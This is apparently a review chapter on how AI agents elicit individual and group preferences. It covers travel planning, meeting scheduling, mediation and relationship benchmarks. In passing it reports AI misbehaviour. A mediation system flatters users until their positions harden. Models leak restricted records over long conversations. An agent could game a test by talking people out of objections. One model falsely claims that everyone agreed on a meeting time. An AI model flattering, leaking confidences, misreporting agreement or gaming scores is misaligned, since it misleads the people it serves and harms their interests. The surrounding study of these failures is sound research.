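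The losses also appear in tests closer to ordinary use. In *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue*, Kartáč, Lango and Dušek (2026) gave eight models the same travel problems, such as finding the last train that arrives before sunset, both alone and within a conversation. All eight, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, did worse in conversation. Combining the user's requests into one message raised the scores. In conversation, the models often gave an answer first and justified it afterwards, whereas they reasoned at length when they saw the problem alone. This suggests that an agent should write the profile in a separate step instead of while chatting, though the study did not test profiles.

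On real patients' questions in *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the opening question to 59.0 on the next. This is weaker evidence, because follow-up questions may be harder. Every retrieval method tested in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) also did worse over several turns, so looking up information does not solve the problem.

Training can remove most of the loss, at least in small models. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained models to respond to a request revealed gradually over a conversation as they would to the complete request. Models with 3 to 14 billion parameters then reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance.

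### Profiles that go out of date

A profile that is accurate when the agent writes it can be wrong a month later. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 56 invented users with more than 2,000 preferences between them. Each user gives the agent at least ten tasks in sequence, such as ordering a delivery or booking a trip. Between tasks, a preference may appear, disappear or change. Mara might become a vegetarian, sell her car and stop needing parking, or start to prefer lively restaurants to quiet ones.

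The agent has to infer these changes from new conversations and from records of what the user has browsed, ordered and reviewed, mixed with irrelevant activity. A preference that disappears may be especially easy to miss, because the only evidence could be that the user stops mentioning it, as when Mara no longer asks about parking.

The researchers compared three ways of giving the agent this history. It could read everything, keep its own notes and update them before each task, or search a store of past records. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best results, completing 50.3% of tasks with the full history, 45.4% with its own notes and 43.0% with search. GPT-5 completed 44.1%, 42.1% and 41.0% respectively. Some weaker models did better with notes, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which improved from 33.1% to 37.8%. Notes seem to help a model that has trouble using a long history, but they leave out information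 a stronger model could have used.

The agents generally performed worse as the sequence of tasks went on, whether they had the full history or a memory. Chen and colleagues attribute the decline with full histories to the growing amount of text. They argue that with a memory, mistakes also accumulate, because each update starts from the previous notes. If the agent wrongly records that Mara refuses to walk, it may read her next taxi ride as confirmation.

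The agents were also bad at noticing when they needed to ask. The Claude models averaged 27.4 on tasks where the agent had to get missing information from the user or the environment, compared with 46.0 on tasks where the history was enough. So an agent that isn't sure whether an old preference still applies can't be relied on to check.

### Whether models can use a correct profile

Agents would still make mistakes even with a perfect profile. When Chen and colleagues gave the agents the user's true preferences for each task, the Claude models averaged 51.2 and the DeepSeek models 52.7. Not all the remaining failures concern preferences, since the agents also had to operate 66 tools. But in an analysis of two DeepSeek models, most errors in the ordinary test were about preferences. For example, the agents often chose a popular or highly rated option over one that suited the user.

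Hosseini and colleagues tested how models interpret rankings without tools or conversation. They gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and OSS-120B complete or partial rankings and asked where an item ranked, which of two options someone preferred, or how many people preferred one option to another. When the rankings determined the answer, the models made almost no mistakes on the first two kinds of question with up to 100 items, but began to fail at 200. When the rankings didn't determine the answer, accuracy was far lower, and close to zero in several settings. In these cases, the models did best when an item was missing from a list and worst when no item was missing but the answer still couldn't be determined.

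A profile of Mara's tastes has far fewer than 100 entries, so an agent should rarely misread an answer the profile contains. The greater danger is that it will fill a gap with an assumption, such as that the top-ranked item outweighs everything else. Telling models not to make assumptions did not reliably prevent this, and it happened whether the rankings were given as structured data or in ordinary sentences. Models that could write and run code stopped making mistakes with long lists. But when the rankings did not settle a comparison between bundles, they still answered wrongly every time, because they wrote the same assumption into their programs.

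Ties can make a request impossible to satisfy even when the profiles are complete. Suppose Mara, Ben and Cal each have a hotel room. Mara and Cal both want Ben's room most, and Ben would be equally happy with either of theirs, which he prefers to his own. They want an arrangement in which no group could have traded their original rooms and left at least one of its members better off and none of its members worse off. If Ben swaps with Mara, he could have swapped with Cal instead, which would have made Cal happier and Ben just as happy. If he swaps with Cal, the same is true of Mara, and no other arrangement works either.

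GPT-5.2 was good at recognising impossible requests with 10 people, but with 30 it did no better than the other models. Telling the models that they could answer "no solution" helped them recognise impossible requests, but also made them reject more requests that did have a solution. As with gaps in a ranking, a standard algorithm can quickly check whether a solution exists.

### What helps

One remedy is to replace the free-form summary with fixed fields. After Mara's remark about the walk, the agent would have to fill in what she prefers, what she would accept and whether the entry applies only to tonight. This makes it harder to leave out the strength of a preference by accident, but the agent could still fill in the fields incorrectly.

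*Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (Yoon, Kim and Kim, 2026) compared several kinds of record. GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and three smaller models had to use a user's earlier conversations and bookings to fill in details missing from a request. For instance, someone who has chosen a cheap restaurant, a free attraction and a compact car would probably want an economy flight. On requests with no other context, the models averaged an F1 score of 35.3 when they read the full history and 34.7 when they used LangMem, which keeps a structured profile. When the current conversation supplied some details, LangMem did slightly better, with 61.9 compared with 58.2 for the full history.

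Checking the record against the evidence helped much more. In PREFINE, the researchers' own method, a model writes a short hypothesis about the user's preferences after each session. A verifier compares the hypothesis with everything the user has said and done so far, and sends it back for revision if the evidence doesn't support it. This raised the average score on requests without context to 60.6.

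To find out which part of the method mattered, Yoon and colleagues removed the verifier and tested three of the smaller models. On requests without context, these models scored 29.7 with the full history and 21.5 with an unchecked hypothesis. After up to five rounds of unchecked rewriting, the score fell to 13.4. With the verifier, it was 57.9. Rewriting a summary without checking it against the evidence can therefore make it much worse. The test covered only five kinds of preference, none of which changed over time, and scores fell when a user's history contained conflicting choices.

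An agent could make such checks easier by storing the respondent's words with each entry. If Mara's profile contained "prefers a shorter walk" next to "I'd rather not, but it's fine", a reader could see how strong her objection was. PREFINE checks hypotheses against the whole history instead of individual quotations, so its results support the principle of checking against the evidence but not this design. The detection scores from *DIAL-SUMMER* suggest that a model should not make the final check on how strong a preference is.

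The respondent is the best person to make that check. When Tsaknakis and colleagues let simulated respondents comment on draft summaries, success rose from 73% to 95%, averaged over two models and three kinds of text. Some of this gain came from respondents volunteering wishes the model hadn't asked about, so the increase doesn't measure the value of correction alone. Tsaknakis and colleagues also doubt that real users would give so much feedback.

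Reading the profile back once, at the end, would take less effort. The agent should include the trade-offs as well as the list of wishes. If it says, "You want somewhere cheap and nearby," Mara will probably agree without noticing what is missing. A statement such as "You'd walk half an hour to save money, but you'd rather not" gives her a specific claim to correct.

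## Finding out what several people want at once

Suppose Mara, Ben and Cal are planning a weekend away and add an agent to their group chat. The agent can make all the mistakes it could make with one person, and it also has to divide its attention among three. Mara answers quickly and at length, while Cal has written one line, so the agent could easily learn most of what Mara wants and almost nothing about what Cal wants.

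The agent also has to credit each statement to the right person. If Ben writes "no early starts" and the agent records this under Mara's name, both profiles will be wrong. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers usually train chat models on conversations with a single user. Messages from several people therefore reach the model as one block of text with names attached. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) covers 58 studies and includes reports of assistants that confused speakers or merged several people's views. The review included only studies that described some risk, so it doesn't show how often these errors happen.

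People's preferences can also conflict. Ben wants a seafood dinner, and Cal refuses to eat fish. Both statements are clear, but the agent will notice the conflict only if it records both and compares them. If it then asks Ben to give up the seafood and he says, "Fine, let's skip it," his recorded preference for this dinner is out of date, even though he still likes seafood. He may have agreed only because he usually gives way to Cal.

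### A group chat with hidden wishes

GroupTravelBench, which Cheng and colleagues published in May 2026, tests all of these skills. Its 650 trips involve groups of two to six, including couples, college roommates and three-generation families. DeepSeek-V4-Flash simulates the travellers, whose profiles have 23 entries on average. One man, for example, insists on flying, wants to see no more than four sights a day, refuses to eat Hunan food and would rather avoid luxury hotels.

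Each simulated traveller begins with a message that reveals one to three wishes. After that, travellers aren't allowed to volunteer preferences. They answer when the agent addresses them, object when a proposal conflicts with something they insist on or includes something they refuse, and may ask for facts such as ticket prices. If the agent asks about something that isn't in their profile, they say they don't mind.

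The agent's instructions give it a lot of help with questioning people. They warn that people won't mention a preference unless asked, and they tell the agent to address one person at a time and ask about one to three specific things, such as the most that person would spend.

The conversation lasts up to 15 rounds for an easy trip, 20 for a medium one and 25 for a hard one. The agent must update its record of everyone's preferences every three, four or five rounds, respectively, and then sum up the conflicts it has found, ask for missing information or produce the plan. Submitting the plan ends the conversation, so nobody can object to it.

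### Three tables for each person

The test uses three tables to record each traveller's wishes: the original table, the agent's inferred table and the effective table. The effective table starts as a copy of the original and changes whenever the traveller accepts a compromise.

Suppose Ben's spending limit is 1,500 yuan. The agent asks whether he could go up to 1,800, and he says, "OK, I can manage that." The simulated respondent attaches a hidden note with the new limit. The program removes the note before the agent sees the message and uses it to update Ben's effective table. The agent should now change the limit in its inferred table to 1,800. Nobody accepts more than two compromises, and some travellers won't give up anything they feel strongly about, so the agent can't resolve every conflict by asking the same easy-going person to give way.

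The main profile score, preference completeness, is the recall of the inferred tables against the effective ones, added up over the group. Because recall ignores extra entries, the score drops for only some of the compromises an agent misses. It drops if the agent leaves Ben's limit at 1,500, but not if Ben gives up the seafood dinner and the agent leaves it in his table.

A single completeness score for the whole group also hides uneven attention. Suppose the three friends have ten wishes each. An agent that records all ten of Mara's but only four each of Ben's and Cal's scores 60%, the same as one that records six for each person.

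A separate score measures how evenly the final plan treats people:

fairness = 100 × lowest traveller's score / highest traveller's score

If the plan is worth 10 points to Mara, 8 to Ben and 4 to Cal, its fairness is 40%. A plan worth only 2 points to each would get 100%, so fairness means little without the points.

### What the agents found out

The table shows the averages for all nine models. The judge's score is out of 100.

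| Model | Completeness | Fairness | Valid plans | Judge's score | Rounds used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64% | 54% | 8% | 92.3 | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 31% | 48% | 1% | 85.2 | 8.9 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 31% | 52% | 7% | 57.3 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 30% | 45% | 12% | 62.2 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 26% | 49% | 3% | 45.4 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 22% | 48% | 0% | 24.8 | 2.3 |
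| Qwen3.5-Flash | 21% | 42% | 1% | 43.7 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 18% | 49% | 1% | 21.3 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, no reasoning | 18% | 42% | 1% | 22.9 | 4.2 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro recorded 64% of the travellers' preferences, and no other model recorded more than 31%. The opening messages alone contain between 4% and 13% of an average profile, so the models at the bottom of the table learned little by asking. Four models used fewer than three rounds on average, so many of their conversations probably ended before the first interim summary was due. None came close to using all its rounds.

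DeepSeek-V4-Pro's lead may be partly due to the set-up. A model from the same family played the travellers and may have phrased things in a way that was easy for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to interpret. GPT-5.1 also ran without step-by-step reasoning, unlike most of the other models.

A conversation that looks competent is weak evidence that the agent has found out what people want. GPT-5.1 had the longest conversations and the second-highest score from the judge, but recorded only 31% of the preferences. Qwen3.6-Max recorded the same share, and the judge scored it 28 points lower. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, looked for invented facts and assessed how the agent used tools, asked questions and handled conflicts, and whether the plan allowed for things like meals and rest. It had instructions not to score what the automatic checks already covered. An agent could therefore score well by asking clear questions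 and dealing sensibly with the answers, even if the conversation never reached most of the subjects that mattered. A person reading the chat could be misled in the same way, because they wouldn't see the wishes that nobody mentioned.

The low share of valid plans is weak evidence of how well the agents elicited preferences, because a plan also had to pass nine checks, such as whether each night had a hotel and each attraction was open. By far the most common fault was a missing journey between two places in the same city.

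Results were worse for larger groups. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's completeness fell from 76% for pairs to 57% for groups of six, and fairness fell from about 75% to about 35% across the models. But the larger groups also took longer trips to more cities, so group size may not explain the whole decline. Fairness also tends to fall as a group grows even if the agent treats everyone alike, because the gap between the luckiest and unluckiest person usually widens.

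All the trips are within China, so the results may not hold for travel elsewhere. Real travellers would also volunteer some of their wishes, and correct mistakes about others when they saw a draft plan. Cal, for example, would presumably object to a fish restaurant, but the agent can't revise its plan in this test.

### Conflict and compromise

Easy trips average 1.8 conflicts and hard ones 14.5. Food is the most common source, causing at least one conflict in 56% of trips.

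The agents seldom resolved these conflicts by getting someone to compromise. DeepSeek-V4-Pro obtained 0.65 compromises per trip and GPT-5.1 obtained 0.26. Averaged over four models, 67% of trips had none. Some of those trips had no conflict to resolve. The figures also exclude requests that travellers refused, so the agents may have asked for compromises more often than they obtained them.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that the agents often missed conflicts because their records were incomplete. A rough calculation supports this. If an agent records each preference with a probability of 31%, independently of the others, it records both sides of a conflict about 10% of the time (0.31 × 0.31). If the probability doubles to about 64%, it records both sides 41% of the time, about four times as often.

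An agent may also have little reason to ask. If it sends Ben to a seafood restaurant and Cal somewhere else, the group loses one point for splitting up but gains two for satisfying Ben's "must". That scores better than persuading Ben to give up the seafood, although the friends may have wanted to eat together.

The test may also score a reluctant compromise too highly. It scores the plan against the effective tables, so if Cal agrees to drop his objection to fish, taking him to a fish restaurant loses no points. An agent could therefore raise its score by talking people out of their objections. Scoring the plan against the original tables as well would show how much each person gave up, and whether one traveller had made most of the concessions.

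Chen and colleagues found no method that had been shown to reliably turn several people's preferences and compromises into a plan that is both feasible and fair. But their review could have missed one, because it left out papers that introduced a method for groups without also describing a risk.

### Finding a time to meet

Arranging a meeting is a simpler version of the problem, because each person's preferences are mostly a list of times. Yang and colleagues published a test of this in April 2026 and later added newer models. The test has 216 scenarios, with DeepSeek-V3 playing the participants. In half of them, everyone gives their availability at the start (full disclosure). In the other half, participants reveal some constraints only when the agent asks (partial disclosure). The agent succeeds if the final time suits everyone whose attendance is required.

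GLM-5.3 did best, with a success rate of 85.2% under full disclosure and 75.0% under partial disclosure. Success fell from 68.5% to 62.3% for Gemini 3 Pro, from 66.4% to 59.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 63.0% to 56.5% for GPT-5.2. With 108 meetings in each condition, a drop of six or seven points for a single model could be due to chance. The models' results are stronger evidence together, because most models did worse when they had to ask.

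Even with full disclosure, many meetings failed. To find out why, Yang and colleagues kept the participants' constraints the same but had the agent talk only to one organiser, who answered from everyone's calendars. Success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points for all four models, under both kinds of disclosure. GPT-5.2, for example, went from 63.0% to 94.4% under full disclosure. They conclude that the main difficulty is keeping track of separate people, more than gathering missing information. The organiser may also have helped by giving everyone's times in a consistent style and by not arguing for a favourite slot. Either way, an agent might do better if it collected each person's times in a table and then used ordinary code to find one that suits everyone.

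An agent can badly lose track of people's replies, as Llama 3 70B did after proposing Wednesday at 10:30 to six people. Rupert replied that he could do only 11:00 or 14:00 that day because of critical system maintenance, and Oliver asked for 11:00 or 13:00. The model announced that everyone agreed on 10:30 and told Rupert that the time worked for him too. Given these replies, it could have suggested 11:00, which suited both men, and checked it with the other four.

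The success rates are unstable. When GPT-4o-mini played the participants instead, success fell by 3 to 28 points, depending on the agent and the type of disclosure. Qwen3-30B succeeded 47.5% of the time in the main results but about 70% of the time in the baseline runs for the organiser test. Comparisons within each set of runs are more informative than any single rate.

### Interviewing each side before a mediation

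A mediator is a neutral person who helps people in a dispute reach an agreement. Mediators often speak to each side privately first, a stage called pre-mediation, but many skip it to save time or money. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) cites a survey in which 34% of mediators held no substantive conversations before the first session in civil cases, and 61% held none in family cases.

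In June 2026, Bergen and Kraus presented a system that conducts these interviews with four GPT-4o modules, each with its own instructions. The dialogue module interviews one person in eight phases:

1. Build rapport.
2. Explore the person's preferences on each issue.
3. Ask which issues matter most and where the person is flexible.
4. Invite them to consider the other side's needs.
5. Discuss how they handle emotions and conflict.
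6. Ask how prepared they feel.
7. Discuss their principles and their relationship with the others.
8. Close the conversation.

During the interview, a prediction module estimates how much each issue matters to the person, as well as states such as their frustration and trust. A critic module checks every message before the person sees it and can send it back for problems such as asking two questions at once. After the interview, a summary module writes a report of at most one page for a human mediator. The report ranks the person's preferences, separates what is non-negotiable from what is flexible, and suggests how to begin the joint session and where to look for a compromise.

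Bergen and Kraus tested the system with 38 students who imagined a dispute with two roommates about chores, guests and quiet hours. Twenty students talked with the system and 18 with a professional mediator, each for 8 to 10 minutes. Trust in the mediator and confidence in a good outcome rose significantly in both groups.

The prediction module also estimated the students' preferences more accurately than the human mediators did. Its root-mean-square error was 0.61 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.95 for the mediators. The module's error fell as the conversation went on, so it was learning from the answers and not just guessing typical ratings. However, the mediators had to run the conversation while forming their estimates, which made their job harder in one respect. The module and the mediators also assessed different groups of students, so some of the gap may be because one group's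 preferences were easier to estimate.

The interviews seem to have changed the preferences they were meant to uncover. Students rated the disputed issues as slightly more important after talking to the system (an average change of +0.20) and less important after talking to a human mediator (−0.36). Bergen and Kraus connect this to flattery. The system affirmed what the student had said in 36.6% of its messages, compared with 18.9% for the mediators. If Mara says she needs quiet after ten and the agent keeps calling this perfectly reasonable, she may become less willing to give way. Bergen and Kraus did not test this explanation directly, and the groups were small.

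The critic had rejected only 2.6% of messages, probably because each compliment was harmless by itself. For a second study with 22 students, Bergen and Kraus instructed the dialogue module to challenge vague answers and ask what would happen if a roommate saw things differently. They also made the critic stricter. The share of affirming messages fell to 16.8%, but students' trust no longer rose significantly. Bergen and Kraus don't report whether the issues still became more important to the students in the second study, so we don't know whether the new instructions solved the original problem.

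Bergen and Kraus also did not test whether the reports were accurate or helped a mediator run a joint session. The system has information from only one side, so it can report that Mara would give up her say over guests in return for quiet evenings, but not whether that trade would suit Ben. A mediator has to compare the reports to find out.

An agent that interviewed everyone could make this comparison itself, but it would have to keep confidences. Yang and colleagues tested a related skill by having models guard restricted records, such as salary data, while authorised and unauthorised users asked for them. Claude Sonnet 5's score for protecting the records fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 in the tenth. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9, but gave authorised users what they asked for only about 60% of the time. In a mediation, an agent with the first weakness might tell Ben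 how much Mara is willing to concede, while one with the second might withhold an offer she wanted it to pass on.

### Mediating while people talk

An agent can also join the discussion and work out what people want from what they say to each other. *PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tests this with six scenarios from Harvard Law School's negotiation training materials. In one, a drug company and a health insurer have to agree on the price and terms of sale of a new antidepressant. Claude Sonnet 4 plays the parties, who start with a ranking of the options on each topic. The agent acts as mediator, following the conversation and deciding when to speak and what to say, without interviewing the parties.

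Liu and colleagues measure progress by having GPT-4.1 read each message, update the speaker's position on any topic it mentions, and score how closely each pair of parties agrees, from 0 to 1. They then average these scores over all pairs. They had first tried to track how strongly each party preferred one option to another, but this produced no clear trend, partly because the parties kept inventing new options, as real negotiators do. Human annotators judged 83.5% of the extracted positions to be correct and 11% to be wrong, and were unsure about the rest. The method tracks what people say, not what they privately want, so if Ben gives way out of politeness, agreement appears to rise.

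Liu and colleagues compared conversations with no mediator, a generic mediator, and a "socially intelligent" mediator. The socially intelligent mediator looked for misunderstandings, bad feeling, faulty reasoning and breakdowns in communication before deciding whether to speak. Both mediators used GPT-4.1. The table shows how many percentage points agreement rose between the first ten turns and the last ten.

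| Parties' behaviour | No mediator | Generic mediator | Socially intelligent mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 18.7 | 20.1 | 22.6 |
| Avoiding difficult topics | 17.5 | 14.3 | 13.3 |
| No particular style | 11.4 | 10.9 | 11.4 |
| Competing | 6.8 | 7.0 | 10.7 |

The socially intelligent mediator seemed to help when the parties were competing or accommodating. When they avoided difficult topics, agreement rose most without a mediator, perhaps because interruptions disturbed a consensus that was already forming. Each figure averages only 30 conversations, so the smaller differences may be noise.

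GPT-4.1 also graded each intervention on how well it addressed the problems in the conversation. The grades barely correlated (0.01) with whether agreement then rose faster. Liu and colleagues suggest that entrenched parties reject even good advice, and that a good mediator sometimes reveals a hidden disagreement, which temporarily lowers agreement. If a mediator's question leads Cal to admit that he won't eat fish, the group is further from a decision but knows more about what he wants.

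The measurements may also be at fault. An intervention's effect was measured as the change in trend between the five turns before it and the five after, a short period in a long negotiation. The judge, GPT-4.1, may have rated its own interventions too highly. In a comparison on one scenario, it gave them an average of 4.8 out of 5 and gave o4-mini's 3.9, although agreement rose slightly more with o4-mini as the mediator.

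## Finding out how people stand to one another

Even a complete list of what each friend wants can leave out facts about their relationships, and overlooking these would spoil the weekend. Cal would happily share a room with Mara but not with Ben, so his answer to "Would you share a room?" depends on who the roommate is. Ben usually gives way to Cal, so he may agree to Cal's ideas without liking them. Cal has borrowed the money for the trip from Mara and doesn't want Ben to know. An agent that has been told about the loan, but not that it's a secret, might mention it in the group chat while explaining the budget.

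### Relationships as a graph

An agent can record these facts as a directed graph, in which each person is a point and each relationship is a labelled arrow from one person to another. Direction matters because Ben can defer to Cal without Cal deferring to Ben. *AgentSocialBench* (2026), a test of privacy among agents that act for different people, uses a graph like this, with labels for the context and closeness of each relationship.

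Suppose the agent questions the three friends and writes down three links:

| Link | True graph | Agent's graph |
|---|---|---|
| Ben defers to Cal | yes | yes |
| Cal won't share a room with Ben | yes | yes |
| Cal owes Mara money | yes | no |
| Mara and Cal are a couple | no | yes |

The agent invented the last link because Mara and Cal are travelling in the same car. Recall and precision work as they do for a list of preferences. The agent found two of the three true links, so recall is 2/3. Two of the three links it recorded are true, so precision is also 2/3.

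An agent that misses the loan may do no harm, but one that mistakes Mara and Cal for a couple could book them a double bed.

The scores also depend on rules the test's designer has to set. If the test counted a couple as two links, one in each direction, the agent's precision would fall to 2/4. If the agent had recorded that Cal defers to Ben, it would have missed a true link and invented a false one, so precision and recall would both fall to 1/3.

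The share of pairs the agent got right would be a simpler score, but a misleading one, because most pairs in a larger group may have no link worth recording. Six people form 30 ordered pairs. If only five of those pairs have a link, an agent that records nothing is right about the other 25, or 83%, but its recall is zero because it found none of the links.

### Tests that cover part of the task

No published test seems to score a relationship graph that an agent has built by asking people questions. Several tests cover part of the task. *SocialMaze* (2025) includes questions about who gets on with whom, but the input states every relationship. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (2025), an agent questions simulated employees who are linked in a company graph, but the score depends on what it learns about the company's data. *HugAgent*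 (2025) scores graphs built from interviews, but each graph links one person's beliefs.

In the closest test, models read about people instead of asking them questions. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Fall Short*, used the background stories from murder mystery games, where each player gets a different character's account of events. Human annotators labelled the relationships between characters, including secret ones, in 24 of these games. In one example, a man doesn't know that his brother is his wife's lover and the biological father of his son.

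GPT-4 Turbo, tested in late 2023, did best of three models. From a single character's account, it found 26.9% of the relationships (recall), and 28.3% of those it recorded were correct (precision). From all the accounts together, precision was similar (26.7%), but recall fell to 8.2%. Zhao and colleagues then had it consider every pair of characters separately. Recall rose to 23.8%, but precision fell to 1.4%, because the model often made up a relationship when the story didn't mention one. An agent that fills in a table of everyone's relationships could make the same mistake, so it needs to be able to leave a cell empty.

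These were old models reading very long stories, with 163 possible labels, so the scores are a poor guide to how a current agent would do with three friends. Zhao and colleagues' way of recording relationships is still useful, because they made a separate graph for each character's view as well as a combined one. If Mara tells the agent that Ben and Cal are close, the agent has learned what Mara believes, and Cal may disagree.

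Agents also have to remember relationships that come up in passing. *SocialMemBench* (Owolabi, 2026) tested this with 43 invented group chats and 1,031 questions about them. Some questions were about the relationship between two members, and others were about what one member knew about another. When GPT-4o-mini could read the whole chat, it scored 0.23 out of 1 on the first kind and 0.31 on the second. With any of four common memory systems, which store extracted facts instead of the full text, it scored no more than 0.12 and 0.10.

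One cause is that these systems often file a fact under the person who said it. If Ben writes, "Cal hates sharing a room," the system may record that Ben hates sharing. When Owolabi filed facts under the person they described, the score on questions about who held which view rose from between 0.25 and 0.46 to 0.78, but the score on relationships reached only 0.19. Another system had a special link for what one person knows about another, and scored 0.11 on those questions. A graph with the right kinds of link is not enough if the model misses the evidence for them. A stronger model would probably detect more of it. On the smaller groups, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.72 over all types of question when it had the full chat.

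### Learning what others keep private

Other tests give characters relationships and secrets, then score what they learn from each other. *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) presented an early example, a role-playing test with 40 characters and 90 scenarios, such as two friends on a cold camping trip with one blanket. The characters in each pair are family, friends, romantic partners, acquaintances or strangers, and their relationship determines what they know about each other at the start. Friends see each other's whole profile except for secrets, acquaintances see a few public facts, and strangers see nothing.

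GPT-4 judged each conversation on seven scales. The knowledge scale runs from 0 to 10 and rewards a character for gaining new and important information. The secret scale runs from −10 to 0 and penalises leaks.

| Model | Knowledge | Secrets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.73 | −0.14 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.40 | −0.08 |
| Llama-2-70b | 3.11 | −0.14 |
| MPT-30b | 2.11 | −0.07 |

GPT-4 learned the most but was no better than the other models at keeping secrets. Neither scale is very reliable, though. The scores GPT-4 gave correlated with human ratings at only 0.33 for knowledge and 0.22 for secrets, compared with 0.71 for whether characters achieved their goals. The characters also know their relationship from the start, so the test doesn't show whether they could have found it out.

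In *AgentSense*, Mou, Liang and colleagues (2024) scored more directly how well agents worked out private information. They turned scenes from film and television scripts into 1,225 scenarios, 363 of which included characters with information to hide. The other characters had to work out this information without asking about it. After the conversation, they answered four-option multiple-choice questions about, for example, what a colleague was really thinking.

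GPT-4o did best, with 76.9% correct. However, it got 62% right on a sample of 100 questions when it saw only the description of the scene, without the conversation. This is a kind of no-question baseline, and it suggests that the conversation added only about 15 percentage points. The model got the rest by guessing what people in such situations usually hide.

The baseline also affects how well the test measures secrecy. Mou and colleagues scored the character with the secret by how often the others failed to deduce it. But a character who gave nothing away would still score badly if the others could guess the secret from the setting. Similarly, Ben might guess that Cal has borrowed money because Cal normally doesn't travel, even if the agent hasn't hinted at it.

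### Asking the right person

At work, an agent needs to know who has the information it lacks and whether it may discuss that information with them. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended the earlier role-playing test to groups of three to five agents in 160 workplace scenarios. In one, a manager, a human resources officer and a finance officer are planning layoffs. The human resources officer knows that one employee is on protected leave and must not reveal this. Every agent receives a guide to what subjects each role knows about, and can write to the whole group or privately to one member.

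GPT-5.2 judges the conversations on four measures:

- Disclosure alignment is how well agents pass on the facts they are supposed to share, to the right people and through the right channel.
- Inquiry alignment is how well they ask the right expert for the facts they lack. Facts that a colleague volunteers don't count.
- Efficiency is how early in the conversation they receive those facts.
- Critical privacy violations are leaks of restricted information, so a lower figure is better.

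The overall score is the geometric mean of the four measures, so an agent can't make up for a terrible result on one with excellent results on the others. GPT-5 did best of the six models. The table shows its results, from 0 to 100, with ordinary instructions and with three kinds of help: a privacy checklist before each message, fresh notes each turn on what the others know and want, and a running record of the same information.

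| Measure | Ordinary instructions | Privacy checklist | Fresh notes | Running record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | 75.1 | 75.1 | 77.6 | 76.7 |
| Inquiry | 21.6 | 25.2 | 28.8 | 27.8 |
| Efficiency | 98.1 | 92.5 | 98.6 | 99.2 |
| Privacy violations | 8.1 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 7.6 |
| Overall | 52.6 | 59.2 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The agents scored by far the lowest on inquiry. Across all the models, 79.8% of the failures happened because the agent never asked, 10.3% because it asked the wrong person, and 9.9% because it used the wrong channel. Conversations lasted about 18 rounds, but most of the useful exchange was over by the fourth.

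However, the inquiry score may understate GPT-5's performance. GPT-5's efficiency was almost perfect, meaning that it typically received missing facts very early. Every agent had instructions about what to share, so GPT-5's colleagues probably volunteered many facts before it needed to ask. People with hidden preferences are less forthcoming, and an agent that relied on them to volunteer information would learn much less.

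The notes on other people raised GPT-4o's disclosure score from 43.8 to 52.3 and cut its privacy violations from 9.2 to 1.9. But recording other agents' beliefs may not be the best way to prompt questions. When GPT-4o kept a running record of its own plans instead, its inquiry score was higher (33.2 compared with 27.4), although its overall score was lower. An agent may need to track both what each person knows and what it still has to find out.

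### Filling in relationships from stereotypes

An agent that doesn't ask about a relationship may guess. Studies in which models invent social networks show what those guesses might look like. Chang, Chaszczewicz and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Generate Structurally Realistic Social Networks But Overestimate Political Homophily*, gave models 50 invented Americans, described by gender, age, race, religion and political affiliation. The model played one person at a time and chose that person's friends. Homophily is the tendency of similar people to form ties, and the researchers measured it with a ratio:

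cross-party ratio = share of friendships that cross party lines / share expected if people chose friends at random

The ratio of cross-party friendships to the number expected from random choice was 0.34 in GPT-3.5 Turbo's networks when the model could see the friendships formed so far, and 0.18 when it couldn't. If random choice would make half of all friendships cross party lines, a ratio of 0.34 means that only 17% do. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B created no cross-party friendships. The ratio for real connections on Twitter was 0.53, in a study whose sample probably exaggerated the divide.

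More detailed descriptions didn't solve the problem when a model wrote them. GPT-3.5 Turbo listed "social justice" as an interest for 62.5% of the Democrats and 0.2% of the Republicans, so the interests reflected the same stereotype. The networks seemed to understate homophily by race and religion, so the bias didn't simply exaggerate every similarity.

*Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure* (Tonin, Tizzoni and colleagues, October 2026) compared friendships invented by language models with what people had reported about their own friends and family. The researchers based 100 characters on people in an American election survey who had rated, from 1 to 5, how many of their friends or family were Democrats and how many were Republicans. Five open models then chose friends for these characters.

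The models made different mistakes. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and Qwen2.5 72B separated the parties too sharply. Llama 3.1 70B gave people too many friends from their own party and too few from the other, each by more than one point on the five-point scale. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B mostly gave people too few Republican friends, even when the person was a Republican.

A network could also look realistic overall and still be wrong about individuals. Tonin and colleagues found that two networks with nearly the same level of political sorting could give the same person quite different friends. An elicitation agent needs to know how Ben and Cal in particular get on. If it seats them at opposite ends of the table because they support rival parties, it may separate two best friends.

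These studies are indirect evidence. They used older models, which had to invent friendships among strangers from a few facts, whereas an agent in a group chat has much better information. Neither study tested whether a model would abandon its guess when someone contradicted it. A sensible precaution is to record whether each link came from the person concerned, somebody else or the agent's own inference. If the agent had only inferred that Mara and Cal are a couple, it would then have a reason to check before booking them a shared room.

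### When people don't want to tell

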